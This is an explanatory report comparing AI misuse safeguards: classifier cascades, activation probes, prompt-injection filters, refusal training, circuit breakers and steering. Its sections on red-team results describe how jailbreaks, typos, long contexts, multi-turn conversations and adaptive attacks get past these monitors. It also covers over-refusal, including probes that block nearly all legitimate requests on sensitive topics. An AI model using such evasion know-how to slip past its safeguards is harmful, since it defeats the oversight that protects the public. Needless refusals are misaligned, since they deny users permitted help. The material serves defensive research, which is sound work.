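Running a large classifier on every exchange takes a lot of compute, and nearly all of those exchanges are about ordinary things like homework, recipes and computer code. A cascade first runs a lighter check on all traffic and sends only the doubtful cases to the large classifier. Because a flag at the first stage leads to a closer look rather than a refusal, developers can set the first threshold low and accept many false alarms.

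In Anthropic's two-stage cascade, the first stage used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second stage uses 1 unit per exchange, the cascade used an average of about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, less than half the compute needed to run the second stage on everything. The first stage accounted for about 77% of the cascade's compute (0.33 of the 0.43 units).

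So further savings would come mainly from making the first stage cheaper to run. Halving its running cost would lower the total to 0.27, while passing on 5% of traffic instead of 10% would lower it only to 0.38.

The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. Much of this saving came from newer models and better engineering, since the updated second-stage classifier already used three times less compute by itself.

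The saving comes with the risk that the first stage will miss a harmful exchange, which the second stage then never checks. A cascade therefore cannot catch more than its first stage does. If the first stage flags 98% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches about 93%. Anthropic set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in its own red-teaming records, but that doesn't guarantee it will flag kinds of attack missing from those records.

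Red teamers found 5 high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries against the cascade, almost exactly the same rate as for the exchange classifier. No participant in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions as detailed as an unguarded model's. According to a footnote, however, expert red teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for this system, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

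Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI also uses two tiers for some high-risk subjects. Its first tier looks for a topic, such as biology, whereas Anthropic's looks for signs of a harmful exchange. The topic check is coarser. It probably misses less, but it sends every innocent biology question on for closer inspection.

### The January 2026 system

Anthropic's final design replaces the first-stage classifier with an activation probe, which adds almost no computation because it reuses numbers the guarded model has already computed. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to an exchange classifier. For that traffic, the system compares a weighted average of the two scores (55% probe, 45% classifier) with a threshold.

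By the same arithmetic, a first stage that needs almost no computation lowers the average from 0.43 units per exchange in the earlier cascade to about 0.055. That is roughly an eightfold cut, which agrees with the figure in the paper, and about one-fortieth of what the single exchange classifier uses. Anthropic reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to computation on Claude Opus 4 traffic, down from 23.7% for the first generation.

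The table gives the four designs as Cunningham and colleagues compare them. The first row is a rebuilt version of the 2025 design.

| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | Computing cost (separate filters = 100) | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 100 | 0.073% |
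| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.89 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. The only high-risk vulnerability they found took 30 hours to find, and none of their jailbreaks got the system to answer all eight questions in even half the detail of an unguarded model.

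One vulnerability is too few to establish that the final system is stronger than the cascade. There is better evidence for reading both sides of the conversation. The three designs that do so had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, while the old rate would have produced about 19, but the rewards, some of the questions and the guarded models changed between campaigns.

Anthropic designed these tests, paid the attackers and graded the results. It had a strong interest in a good outcome, though it published the one vulnerability and the footnote about the cascade. According to the paper's acknowledgements, the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and FAR.AI, a research organisation, also attacked various versions of the system, but the published counts come from Anthropic's own programme. The classifiers cover only one family of weapons, so these figures don't show how well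 the method would work against cyberattacks or fraud, where harmless and harmful requests look more alike.

### Flags per ten million exchanges

Small refusal rates still affect many people on a busy service. In 10 million exchanges, a rate of 0.38% means 38,000 refusals, while the newer system's rate of 0.05% means 5,000, or 33,000 fewer.

Suppose 100 of the 10 million exchanges are truly harmful and each system catches 95 of them. About one in 400 flags is then correct for the system that raises 38,000, compared with about one in 53 for the system that raises 5,000. The provider could plausibly have people review a sample of the 5,000 flags and learn something from it, while reviewers of the 38,000 would see almost nothing but mistakes.

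Anthropic describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. This somewhat overstates the improvement, because the two figures come from different traffic, models and rules. Anthropic's rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073% of production traffic. The final system refuses about a third less than that, but slightly more than the exchange classifier or the cascade did. It reduces computation far more than it reduces refusals.

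The 0.05% figure comes from a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, in which the system recorded its verdicts without acting on them. This is a good way to measure false alarms because the traffic is real, but it cannot measure how users respond to a refusal, such as by rewording a harmless question until it passes.

### Outside tests of whole safeguard stacks

In July 2026, FAR.AI tested four companies' flagship models against common jailbreaks (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The researchers assembled 67 known techniques and tried 1,000 random combinations of them on each model, plus 500 chosen by experts. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

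On xAI's Grok 4.5, 63 of the random combinations and 385 of the expert ones were universal jailbreaks. On Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the counts were 18 and 231. No combination of either kind was a universal jailbreak on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding a universal jailbreak at random cost an average of about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini.

These tests measure a whole safeguard stack at once, so the two clean results reflect refusal training as well as filters. The tests do show a large difference between companies. Timm and colleagues argue that companies with weaker safeguards could close much of this gap with methods others have already described publicly, including independent filters on inputs and outputs.

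Finding no successful attack in 1,000 random attempts is also compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.4%. With more than 100 million possible combinations, many thousands might still work. FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses. The clean results are therefore evidence of protection against casual attackers with public tools, but little evidence of protection against adaptive ones. The experts who broke Anthropic's intermediate cascade used automated tools and a lot of effort, which makes them much closer to adaptive attackers.

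### Outside tests of individual filters

Many companies that build on other firms' models use ready-made filters, which researchers can test separately. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) ran several on about 105,000 prompts from 18 sources. The table shows the share of each attack type that three of them caught. Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard are Meta's classifiers. The third column is a general-purpose Llama model that Fomin asked to judge each prompt. In indirect injection, a document, email or web page contains instructions that divert the model from its user's task.

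| | Prompt Guard 2 | Llama Guard | Llama model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 36.7% | 97.4% | 85.8% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 28.9% | 60.0% |
| Indirect injection | 37.3% | 27.4% | 7.1% |
| Attempts to extract hidden information | 100.0% | 15.2% | 31.8% |
| Harmless prompts wrongly flagged | 0.4% | 3.0% | 4.4% |

Llama Guard caught nearly every plainly worded harmful request but fewer than a third of the jailbreaks. Prompt Guard 2 caught more jailbreaks but far fewer plain requests. Neither would be adequate alone as a general safety filter, but using both might be more useful than using two copies of one. Fomin works for Zenity, a security company, and proposes a competing method in the same paper, but he did not build the products behind these results.

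The filter that prompts a model for a judgment detected between 11% and 93% of indirect injections, depending on which of four versions of the instructions it used. The version that caught 93% also flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one of the test sets.

Two specialised prompt-injection filters failed in opposite ways. ProtectAI's flagged only 4.2% of harmless prompts but caught just 8% of indirect injections. Deepset's caught 99.8% of attacks but wrongly flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts. A vendor could truthfully advertise either filter by citing only its better figure, so a buyer needs both the detection rate and the false-positive rate from the same test.

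### Prompt injection under strict limits

In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, researchers at the University of Nottingham tested how many attacks a filter catches when its operator keeps the false positive rate at a tolerable level. LLM Guard, a widely available toolkit that relies on a ProtectAI classifier, caught 33% of an ordinary set of injection attacks with false positives limited to 5%. None of the detectors the researchers trained themselves did as well.

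On the set whose harmless prompts contain suspicious wording, LLM Guard caught none of the 339 attacks at a 1% limit and only one at 5%. It scored the harmless lookalikes so high that no threshold could separate them from real attacks. DeBERTa, the researchers' best detector at the 1% limit, caught 35% on average, but this varied widely with its training examples. On the ordinary set, none of the researchers' detectors caught more than 12% at that limit. The researchers trained these detectors on only 694 prompts, so a company with more data might do better.

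A 1% limit is also twenty times looser than the 0.05% at which Anthropic's final system operates. Anthropic's classifiers have an easier task in one respect, because most traffic has nothing to do with weapons, whereas an instruction in an email may be an attack or something the user wants the agent to read.

False positive rates depend heavily on the text used to measure them. In *GuardrailAgent* (2026), Llama Guard 4 flagged 0.1% of a set of harmless prompts, Prompt Guard 0.6% and OpenAI's moderation service 2.2%. Fomin had measured 3.0% for Llama Guard, thirty times as high. The two papers used different harmless prompts and may have used different versions of the filter, so an operator can't use either figure to predict the rate on its own traffic.

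The problem is worse for AI agents, which read a lot of material that is not ordinary prose. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a study of openly available injection filters, found that a filter's false positive rate on prose does not predict its rate on an agent's tool outputs. Changing only the format of the text altered the rate. The paper recommends that operators measure false alarms on their own agent's tool outputs and calculate how many tasks those alarms would block. It also treats its detection rates as upper bounds, because an attacker who knew which filter was in use could lower them.

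A filter's error rate per output needs to be converted to a rate per task because an agent may read dozens of tool outputs in a single task. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs and a task involves 30 of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 26%, assuming the errors are independent. If every flag stops the agent, the operator would lose about a quarter of these legitimate tasks, even though the filter looked accurate in testing. Keeping that loss to 1% would require a filter that wrongly flags only about one harmless output in 3,000.

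## Monitors that read the model's activations

Activation probes take far less compute to run than separate text classifiers, and Anthropic and Google have both run them on live traffic. It is less clear whether they are harder to get past than text filters.

### From activations to a decision

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token, and the list is usually thousands of numbers long. To build a probe, developers collect labelled examples of harmful and harmless prompts, run them through the model and save the activations from one layer, often near the middle of the stack. They use logistic regression to fit one weight per activation so that the weighted sum is high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones. Training the probe leaves the language model unchanged.

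Every token gets its own score, so the developers also need a rule for combining the scores. The simplest is to average them. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, write this mean-pooled linear probe as:

f(S) = (1/n) × (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ)

Here S is a prompt of n tokens, xⱼ is the list of activations at token j, and w is the list of learned weights, so w·xⱼ is the weighted sum for token j. The probe adds a constant b to the average f(S) and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1 with the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). It flags the prompt if σ(f(S) + b) is above a threshold.

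Running a probe on the model's activations takes very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, where even a probe that reads every layer needs only about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

### Why averaging fails on long texts

Suppose harmless tokens score −1, tokens in a harmful passage score +4, and the probe flags any prompt whose average score is above 0. A 60-token prompt with a 20-token harmful passage averages (80 − 40)/60, or about 0.67, so the probe flags it. If the same passage appears in a text of 10,000 tokens, the average is (80 − 9,980)/10,000, or −0.99. This is almost the same as the −1 average of a harmless text, so the probe does not flag it.

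A probe that instead takes the highest token score gets +4 in both cases, however much harmless text surrounds the passage. But each extra token adds another chance of a stray high score. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens has about a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, and one of 900,000 tokens has about a 59% chance, assuming the errors are independent.

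A compromise is to average the scores within short windows and take the highest average. A ten-token window with one stray +4 and nine tokens at −1 averages −0.5, which is below the threshold. A window wholly within the harmful passage still averages +4.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect prompts asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. These prompts can resemble ordinary programming requests.

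They trained the probes on short attack prompts, conversations that gradually turn malicious, harmless questions about security, and ordinary traffic. They set the thresholds using only short attacks and ordinary traffic. The final test added three kinds of material that were not in the training data: very long prompts, known jailbreaks, and new disguised attacks written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The ordinary traffic used in training came from one Google product, while the ordinary traffic in the test came from another and consisted entirely of coding requests. No prompt appeared in more than one of the training, threshold-setting, and test sets.

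The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly program code that the researchers had placed around a short request. They made long attacks from short harmful requests in a similar way.

The researchers compared several ways of combining token scores. An attention probe learns which tokens should count most in the average, but it still averages. The new MultiMax design uses several lists of weights, called heads, takes the highest-scoring token for each head and adds up the results:

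f(S) = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ)

In this formula, vₕ is the list of weights for head h, and yⱼ is the list of activations at token j after a small neural network has transformed them. Another new design computes attention-weighted averages within ten-token windows and takes the highest one. The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 probe designs, and both of the designs they selected used something like MultiMax.

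The table shows the percentage of each kind of attack that a detector missed and the percentage of long harmless prompts it wrongly flagged. The last column is the researchers' overall measure, which weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack because real attacks are rare.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Known jailbreaks missed | New disguised attacks missed | Weighted error |
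|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.2% | 44.8% | 5.35% |
| Highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| AlphaEvolve design | 9.7% | 4.8% | 1.7% | 11.3% | 27.6% | 2.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 3.3% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
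| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

The averaging probe caught most short attacks but missed nearly every long one, as expected from the arithmetic. MultiMax missed almost no long attacks but flagged 7.8% of long harmless prompts, and a version with 20 heads flagged 82% of them. The window design kept both missed attacks and false alarms low.

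Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations for such prompts no longer fit in the processors' memory. The new designs were nearly as accurate after training only on short prompts. A company that expects to retrain its probes often might therefore prefer the new designs.

In the paper's results table, one probe has a weighted error of 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Flash and 2.21% for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. This contradicts the claim in the paper's text that the probe outperformed every language model in the comparison. The best probes did beat the smallest model, Flash Lite, which had an error of 3.71%. Coming close to Flash is still a strong result, because the probes cost less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models.

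The weighted error also hides large gaps on some kinds of prompt. The window probe missed 26% of the conversations that turned malicious over several turns, about twice as many as Flash did. No design was best on every kind of prompt.

#### Combining the probe with a language model

The researchers then built a cascade that allows any prompt the probe scores below a lower threshold, blocks any prompt above an upper threshold, and sends those in between to a language model for judgement. In Anthropic's cascade, by contrast, a high probe score leads only to a closer look. In Google's design, a confident mistake by the probe is final, whether it allows a harmful prompt or blocks a harmless one.

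The cascade with Flash as its second stage had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost. In another comparison, a cascade that sent 8% of prompts to a language model did better than either detector alone. Sending more prompts to the language model than the best setting did increased the error, which suggests that the probe correctly classified some prompts that the language model misclassified.

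The error bars overlap for most settings, so the evidence is much stronger for the saving than for the gain in accuracy. Flash was also a better second stage than Pro at every level of cost, so using the larger model would have had no benefit.

#### What Google claims for its probes

In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues reported that their findings had informed the successful deployment of probes against cyber misuse in public versions of Gemini. They also said that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks, and cited researchers who argue that doing so may be impossible.

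These statements are compatible because probes can screen every prompt for plainly malicious requests with little compute, even if a skilled attacker can still get past them. The study covers only prompts, so it does not show whether a probe could catch harm that first appears in the model's answer.

### Anthropic's combination of probes and classifiers

Anthropic's probe monitors answers. Like the company's first output classifier, it triggers on a single high score, so one misleading token in a long answer could cause a false alarm.

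To prevent this, the developers smooth the scores. During training, they replace each token's score with the average over the latest 16 tokens, so only a sustained run of high scores counts as evidence of harm. In live use they switch to an exponential moving average:

Eₜ = α × zₜ + (1 − α) × Eₜ₋₁

The new average Eₜ mixes the current token's score zₜ with the previous average, in proportions set by α. The server has to store only one number between tokens, compared with 16 for a 16-token window.

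The training labels were also a problem because each one covers a whole exchange, and an exchange that ends in harm may begin innocently. If two exchanges have the same opening and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate of harm throughout the opening, since half the examples with that opening are labelled harmful.

To address this, Anthropic weights the error at each token in proportion to e raised to the smoothed score. A token with a smoothed score of +3 then counts about 400 times as much as a token at −3. This weighting barely penalizes the probe for scoring the innocent opening as harmless, but heavily penalizes a confident false alarm on a harmless exchange. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and using both worked best.

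Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 stored exchanges in which red teamers sought help with weapons. They set each detector to refuse 0.1% of ordinary WildChat conversations. A probe that read all the model's layers missed about 1.4% of attacks, and probes that read fewer layers did worse. The all-layer probe outperformed a small text classifier and nearly matched one about three times as large, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions.

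Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than a pair of text classifiers that took more computing power to run. Weighting the two scores equally was close to the best mix. In a cascade, the probe and classifier stopped more of the stored attacks than the classifier alone while using about a hundredth of the computing power.

To find out why, the researchers measured how similarly the detectors ranked the jailbreak attempts by suspiciousness. The probe and the text classifier agreed less than the two text classifiers did with each other. All three detectors were trained on similar examples, so the probe was probably picking up different signals from the activations. Joint protection depends more on how often both detectors miss the same attack, which the correlation between rankings does not measure.

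These results come from attacks recorded earlier, so nobody could adapt them to the probe. The researchers also chose the mixing proportions using the same attacks they used to measure success, which slightly favours the combination. Red teamers later attacked the complete system, but nobody tested the probe alone against live attacks. In its 2025 work on monitors that use little compute, Anthropic had itself advised adaptive red-teaming before relying on such results.

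### Are probes harder to fool?

In its announcement of the newer classifiers, Anthropic claims that probes are harder to fool than text filters because an attacker can manipulate a model's output much more easily than its internal representations. The announcement includes no test of this claim.

A model has to make sense of a disguised request to answer it, so its activations should contain some trace of what the request means. However, a probe learns whatever pattern best separates its training examples, which may be the harmful meaning, or may be a topic, a typical phrase or a style of writing. Changing the text also changes the activations.

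The Gemini study comes closest to a direct comparison. The window probe missed a smaller share of known jailbreaks than Flash did (2.4% versus 8.7%) but a larger share of new disguised attacks (42.5% versus 20.7%). The comparison is only approximate because the two detectors also had different false positive rates.

#### Alarming words and dangerous topics

In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes that were accurate on familiar data relied on instruction patterns and trigger words. They flagged between 40% and 80% of harmless XSTest prompts, such as a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process. Probes on the first, middle and last layers behaved similarly, so probing deeper layers did not solve the problem.

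*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, reports a stricter test. Schwarz trained probes for five open models on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from standard collections, then tested them on pairs of requests about the same topic. In each pair, one request was for harmful help and the other was for help with legitimate work. For example, a pair might contain a request for help spreading a malicious program and a request for help analysing it after an attack.

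On the broad data, a harmful request had at least a 99.6% chance of scoring higher than a harmless one. On the main set of 70 pairs, that chance fell to 70% to 86%. At the thresholds Schwarz had set on the broad data, the probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. The probe for one Llama model blocked 69 of the 70 harmless ones.

The harmful request scored higher in 83% to 93% of pairs, so the probes had picked up some of the relevant difference, but scores varied so much between topics that no single threshold worked well. When Schwarz chose new thresholds using some of the pairs and tested them on the rest, the average of the miss rate and the false positive rate was still between 23% and 33%. More complex probes trained on the same broad data blocked fewer harmless requests, but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

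Schwarz's probes rarely flagged XSTest prompts, unlike the probes in *False Sense of Security*. They may have been less sensitive to single alarming words than to dangerous topics. Training on matched pairs restored the distinction in all three models where he tried it, so the activations contained the necessary information. His probes were simple and had little training data, so they are a poor guide to the error rates of Google's or Anthropic's probes. Google included harmless security questions in its training data, which should help with this problem.

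Text filters have the same weakness. Schwarz's text-only classifiers also lost accuracy on the matched pairs. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), an audit of detectors of regulatory breaches, found that both probes and text-based guard models relied on shortcuts instead of comparing the text with the rule.

#### Typos

Typing errors are a useful test because they change how a text is written but usually leave its meaning clear. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), of the security company Zenity, cite earlier research that found typing or grammatical errors in over 40% of real inputs to language models. They tested probes on an open Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

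One probe read the activations only at the end of the user's message. With false positives limited to 1%, it caught 97.4% of malicious prompts. Adding a few common typing errors to each message, about three character changes on average, reduced this to 85.4%. In a separate check on three models, an automated judge found that the models still understood the request in 94.6% of cases.

A typo changes the activations sharply at its own position, but most of the effect disappears within about ten tokens. A probe that reads only one position is therefore vulnerable to typos near that position. A more complex neural network reading the same position lost 12.5 percentage points, about as much as the simple linear probe. Probes that read the whole message lost at most 0.5 points.

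The researchers also ran a much harsher test, with typos in about half the words. Probes that picked out the most relevant or highest-scoring tokens lost about 4 points, while one that averaged a small neural network's output over the whole message lost 16.8.

One fix for the single-position probe takes little compute. The server makes a temporary copy of the model's state, adds a fixed phrase of about 30 tokens after the user's message, reads the activations at the end of that phrase, and discards the copy before the model answers. After the probe was retrained with this phrase, the ordinary typos lowered its score by only 0.6 points, compared with 3.7 points when it was trained on examples with typos instead.

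Unfamiliar data caused a much larger drop than typos did. The researchers also trained the probe on all but one of their 29 datasets and tested it on the one left out. On the seven test groups that contained both harmful and harmless prompts, the basic probe caught 38.9% of malicious prompts at a 1% false positive rate, without added typos. The fixed phrase raised this to 47.2%.

*Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) tested the related idea of adding an instruction that asks the model to classify the message. Probes that read the activations after this instruction worked better on unfamiliar datasets, even when the instruction contained no words associated with attacks. The paper does not claim that these probes detect harmfulness itself, because the classification instruction is also a surface pattern.

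#### Fixed opening phrases

The evidence on attacks built on fixed opening phrases is unreliable. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) reported that monitors which read only the prompt missed many of these attacks, and that a probe on the first few tokens of the answer caught them. A later note on the paper withdraws support for all its experimental results because of errors in the evaluation code.

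The remaining argument is theoretical. A monitor that checks whether activations at one layer resemble harmless ones will miss any attack whose activations do resemble them. This is close to true by definition, and it doesn't show how hard such an attack would be to find.

The evidence for using a probe alongside a text classifier is stronger than the evidence that probes are harder to fool. Timm and colleagues also recommend screening text or activations as one of several layers. None of these studies had skilled attackers spend weeks trying to get past a probe on its own, so how well probes resist adaptive attackers is largely unknown.

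### A simple control inside the model

A probe reads the model's internal state but is separate from the model, so the operator can change its threshold or remove it without retraining the model. A bad probe may miss attacks or annoy users, but it cannot make the model itself less capable. The operator needs access to the activations, so a business that uses someone else's model through an API cannot add its own probe.

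A more complex formula for the probe often mattered less than which tokens the probe read, how it combined them and which examples it was trained on.

Schwarz's results also show that a probe designed as a fine-grained control can act as a coarse one. A probe that blocks 69 of 70 legitimate requests on sensitive topics works much like a ban on those topics. Used alone, it would shut out the security professionals and biologists whom access tiers are meant to serve, but it could still be useful as the first stage of a cascade.

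## Changing the model itself: refusal training, steering and unlearning

Whereas a probe leaves the model unchanged, other methods change it so that it declines harmful requests, breaks down when it starts to answer them, or lacks the knowledge to answer. Most of these methods alter the model's parameters, also called weights, and add no computation when the model runs. Steering instead edits the model's activations each time someone uses it.

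### Refusal training

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains how OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to refuse. Both models write out their reasoning before they answer.

The developers start with a policy for each category of risk, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing. They attach the relevant policy to a prompt, tell a model to consult it, and record the model's reasoning and answer. Another model discards the examples with unsafe answers. The developers then train the new model to produce the same reasoning and answer from the prompt alone, so that it learns to apply the policy without being shown it. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model answers many more prompts and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. For o1 and o3, the score depended on whether the model had correctly complied or refused.

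A yes-or-no decision is weak because it depends on what the user seems to want. Yuan and colleagues gave o3 two versions of a question about igniting pyrotechnics from a distance, both asking for the same information. o3 answered one in full and refused the other.

Refusal training also protects some models much better than others. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tested two small open models on HarmBench. With no attack, a Mistral model complied with 57.8% of the harmful requests and a Llama model with 12.4%. Averaged over the no-attack test and nine kinds of attack, the Mistral model complied with 76.7% and the Llama model with 38.1%. Both models are old, and current refusal training may well be better.

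### Scoring the answer instead of the request

For GPT-5, OpenAI replaced this method with one it calls safe-completion training. The model learns three kinds of response. It answers harmless requests directly, gives general guidance where details would be dangerous, and otherwise declines with a reason and some safer alternatives. During reinforcement learning, one scoring model rates how helpful the answer is and another rates how well it complies with the policy, both from 0 to 1. The reward is the product:

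reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose a user asks how thieves steal cars, and the reward is the helpfulness score multiplied by the safety score. A detailed guide might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, for a reward of 0.09. A curt refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A broad overview of well-known methods might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6, so training pushes the model towards the overview. An answer with a safety score of zero gets no reward, however helpful it is.

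OpenAI rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour to match. Previously, the model had to refuse any request that too closely resembled one for advice on wrongdoing. Now the developers ask whether the answer would make it materially easier to cause harm. The model should still refuse if a user openly states a wish to hurt someone, even when the information is general enough to be allowed otherwise.

Yuan and colleagues compared the old and new methods on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four answers to each. In one comparison, two experimental models differed only in their safety training. The model trained with the new method gave safer answers to dual-use prompts and about equally safe answers to plainly harmless or malicious ones. Its answers were also more helpful, and its remaining mistakes were less severe. A comparison between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking showed a similar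 pattern, but those two models differ in many other ways.

OpenAI ran this evaluation on its own models, mostly with another model as the grader. The prompts came from ordinary traffic, so the results are good evidence about everyday use but weak evidence about adaptive attackers. The helpfulness scores cover only answers graded safe, so each model's average comes from a somewhat different set.

### Circuit breakers

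Refusal training leaves a model's abilities in place, so an attacker who gets past the refusal gets the full answer. Zou and colleagues proposed a method called circuit breaking, which is meant to disrupt the internal processing that produces harmful answers.

The developers collect two sets of text. One contains harmful answers, and the other contains material the model should handle as before, such as ordinary conversations and XSTest prompts. They keep a frozen copy of the original model and attach small sets of extra weights, called adapters, to a second copy. Only the adapters change during training. For each piece of text, the developers compare the activations of the two copies at chosen layers and try to reduce this quantity, known as the loss:

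L = a × max(0, cos(u, u′)) + b × ‖k − k′‖

Here u and u′ are the original and new activations on a harmful text, and k and k′ are the original and new activations on a text from the other set, which is to be preserved. The cosine, cos(u, u′), is 1 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Reducing the first term therefore turns the activations on harmful text away from their original direction, and the maximum stops the training from pushing them beyond a right angle. The second term is the distance between k and k′, so reducing it keeps normal behaviour intact.

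The weights on the two terms change during training. At step t of T, a = C(1 − t/2T) and b = C × t/2T, where C is a constant, so training starts with all the weight on disruption and ends with the two terms weighted equally. If the training works, a harmful answer breaks down into a refusal or incoherent text.

Average attack success fell from 38.1% to 3.8% on the Llama model and from 76.7% to 9.8% on the Mistral model. General ability hardly changed. Llama's score on MT-Bench, which tests instruction following, fell from 8.05 to 8.00, and its average on knowledge and reasoning tests fell from 68.8 to 68.3.

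The drawback was that the Llama model's refusal rate on WildChat conversations rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. That increase of 4 percentage points is about ten times what Anthropic's first practical classifiers added on the company's own production traffic, though the two tests used different conversations.

Zou and colleagues also trained probes on the same harmful and harmless texts and used the probes to stop the Llama model's answers. The table compares the methods at the same refusal rate on WildChat. The average covers the test without an attack and the tests with four kinds of attack.

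| | Refusal training only | With linear probe | With small neural probe | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat conversations refused | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.2% | 6.2% |
| Harmful requests answered, no attack | 12.4% | 6.6% | 5.8% | 1.2% |
| Average over the five tests | 32.6% | 9.0% | 6.8% | 3.1% |

A small probe achieved most of the reduction without changing the model. But the comparison favors the probes because none of the attacks targeted them.

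The training data also limited what the circuit breakers covered. When Zou and colleagues trained a model on a single category of harm, it resisted requests in that category well but others less reliably. Training on cybercrime examples protected less against other categories than training on a broad set of harmful and illegal activities did.

### Later attacks on circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues expected the method to work against unanticipated attacks. They reasoned that the activations behind a harmful answer are the same however an attacker obtains it, so developers need to cover only the harmful answers, not every attack. Later tests have cast serious doubt on that assumption.

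The first challenge to circuit breakers came within weeks. In the original paper, an attack that works directly on the model's internal representation of the input succeeded 9.6% of the time against the Llama model. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported a 100% success rate with the same kind of attack. These attacks require access to the weights, so they threaten models with published weights more than chat services.

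In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had experienced red teamers attack four defended models through conversation, as users of a chat service could, with at most 30 minutes for each attempt. One was Cygnet, which the security company Gray Swan AI built with circuit breakers and related methods and offered through an API. Zou and colleagues had reported no successful attacks on Cygnet in nine of their ten tests. The red teamers succeeded against Cygnet on 70.4% of 240 HarmBench requests, and successful attacks took 16.5 minutes on average.

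These figures are not directly comparable, because the original tests were mostly automated and used a single message, and Zou and colleagues limited their claims to single-message conversations. But real users hold longer conversations. The red teamers also succeeded more often against Cygnet than against the plain circuit-breaker model, although Cygnet had done better in the automated tests. A developer who chose between the two using the automated scores would have picked the one more vulnerable to the red teamers' attacks.

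*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) offers an explanation. The researchers found that during successful multi-turn attacks on a Llama model with circuit breakers, the model's activations tended to look more harmless than harmful. If so, the activations behind a harmful answer do depend on how the conversation reached it, and a circuit breaker trained on the activations that usually accompany harmful answers may never be triggered.

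By October 2025, automated attacks had caught up with human ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), an attack that adapted to circuit breakers succeeded against them on 100% of HarmBench requests. Against MetaSecAlign, a defence for AI agents, attacks succeeded 2% of the time on a fixed benchmark and 96% of the time once they adapted to the defence.

### Steering

Steering changes a model's behaviour without retraining it. While the model processes a token, the operator's software adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations at one layer:

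h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original list of activations, v is the steering vector, and α sets the strength. Developers can find v by averaging the activations over texts that express a concept and subtracting the average over texts that do not.

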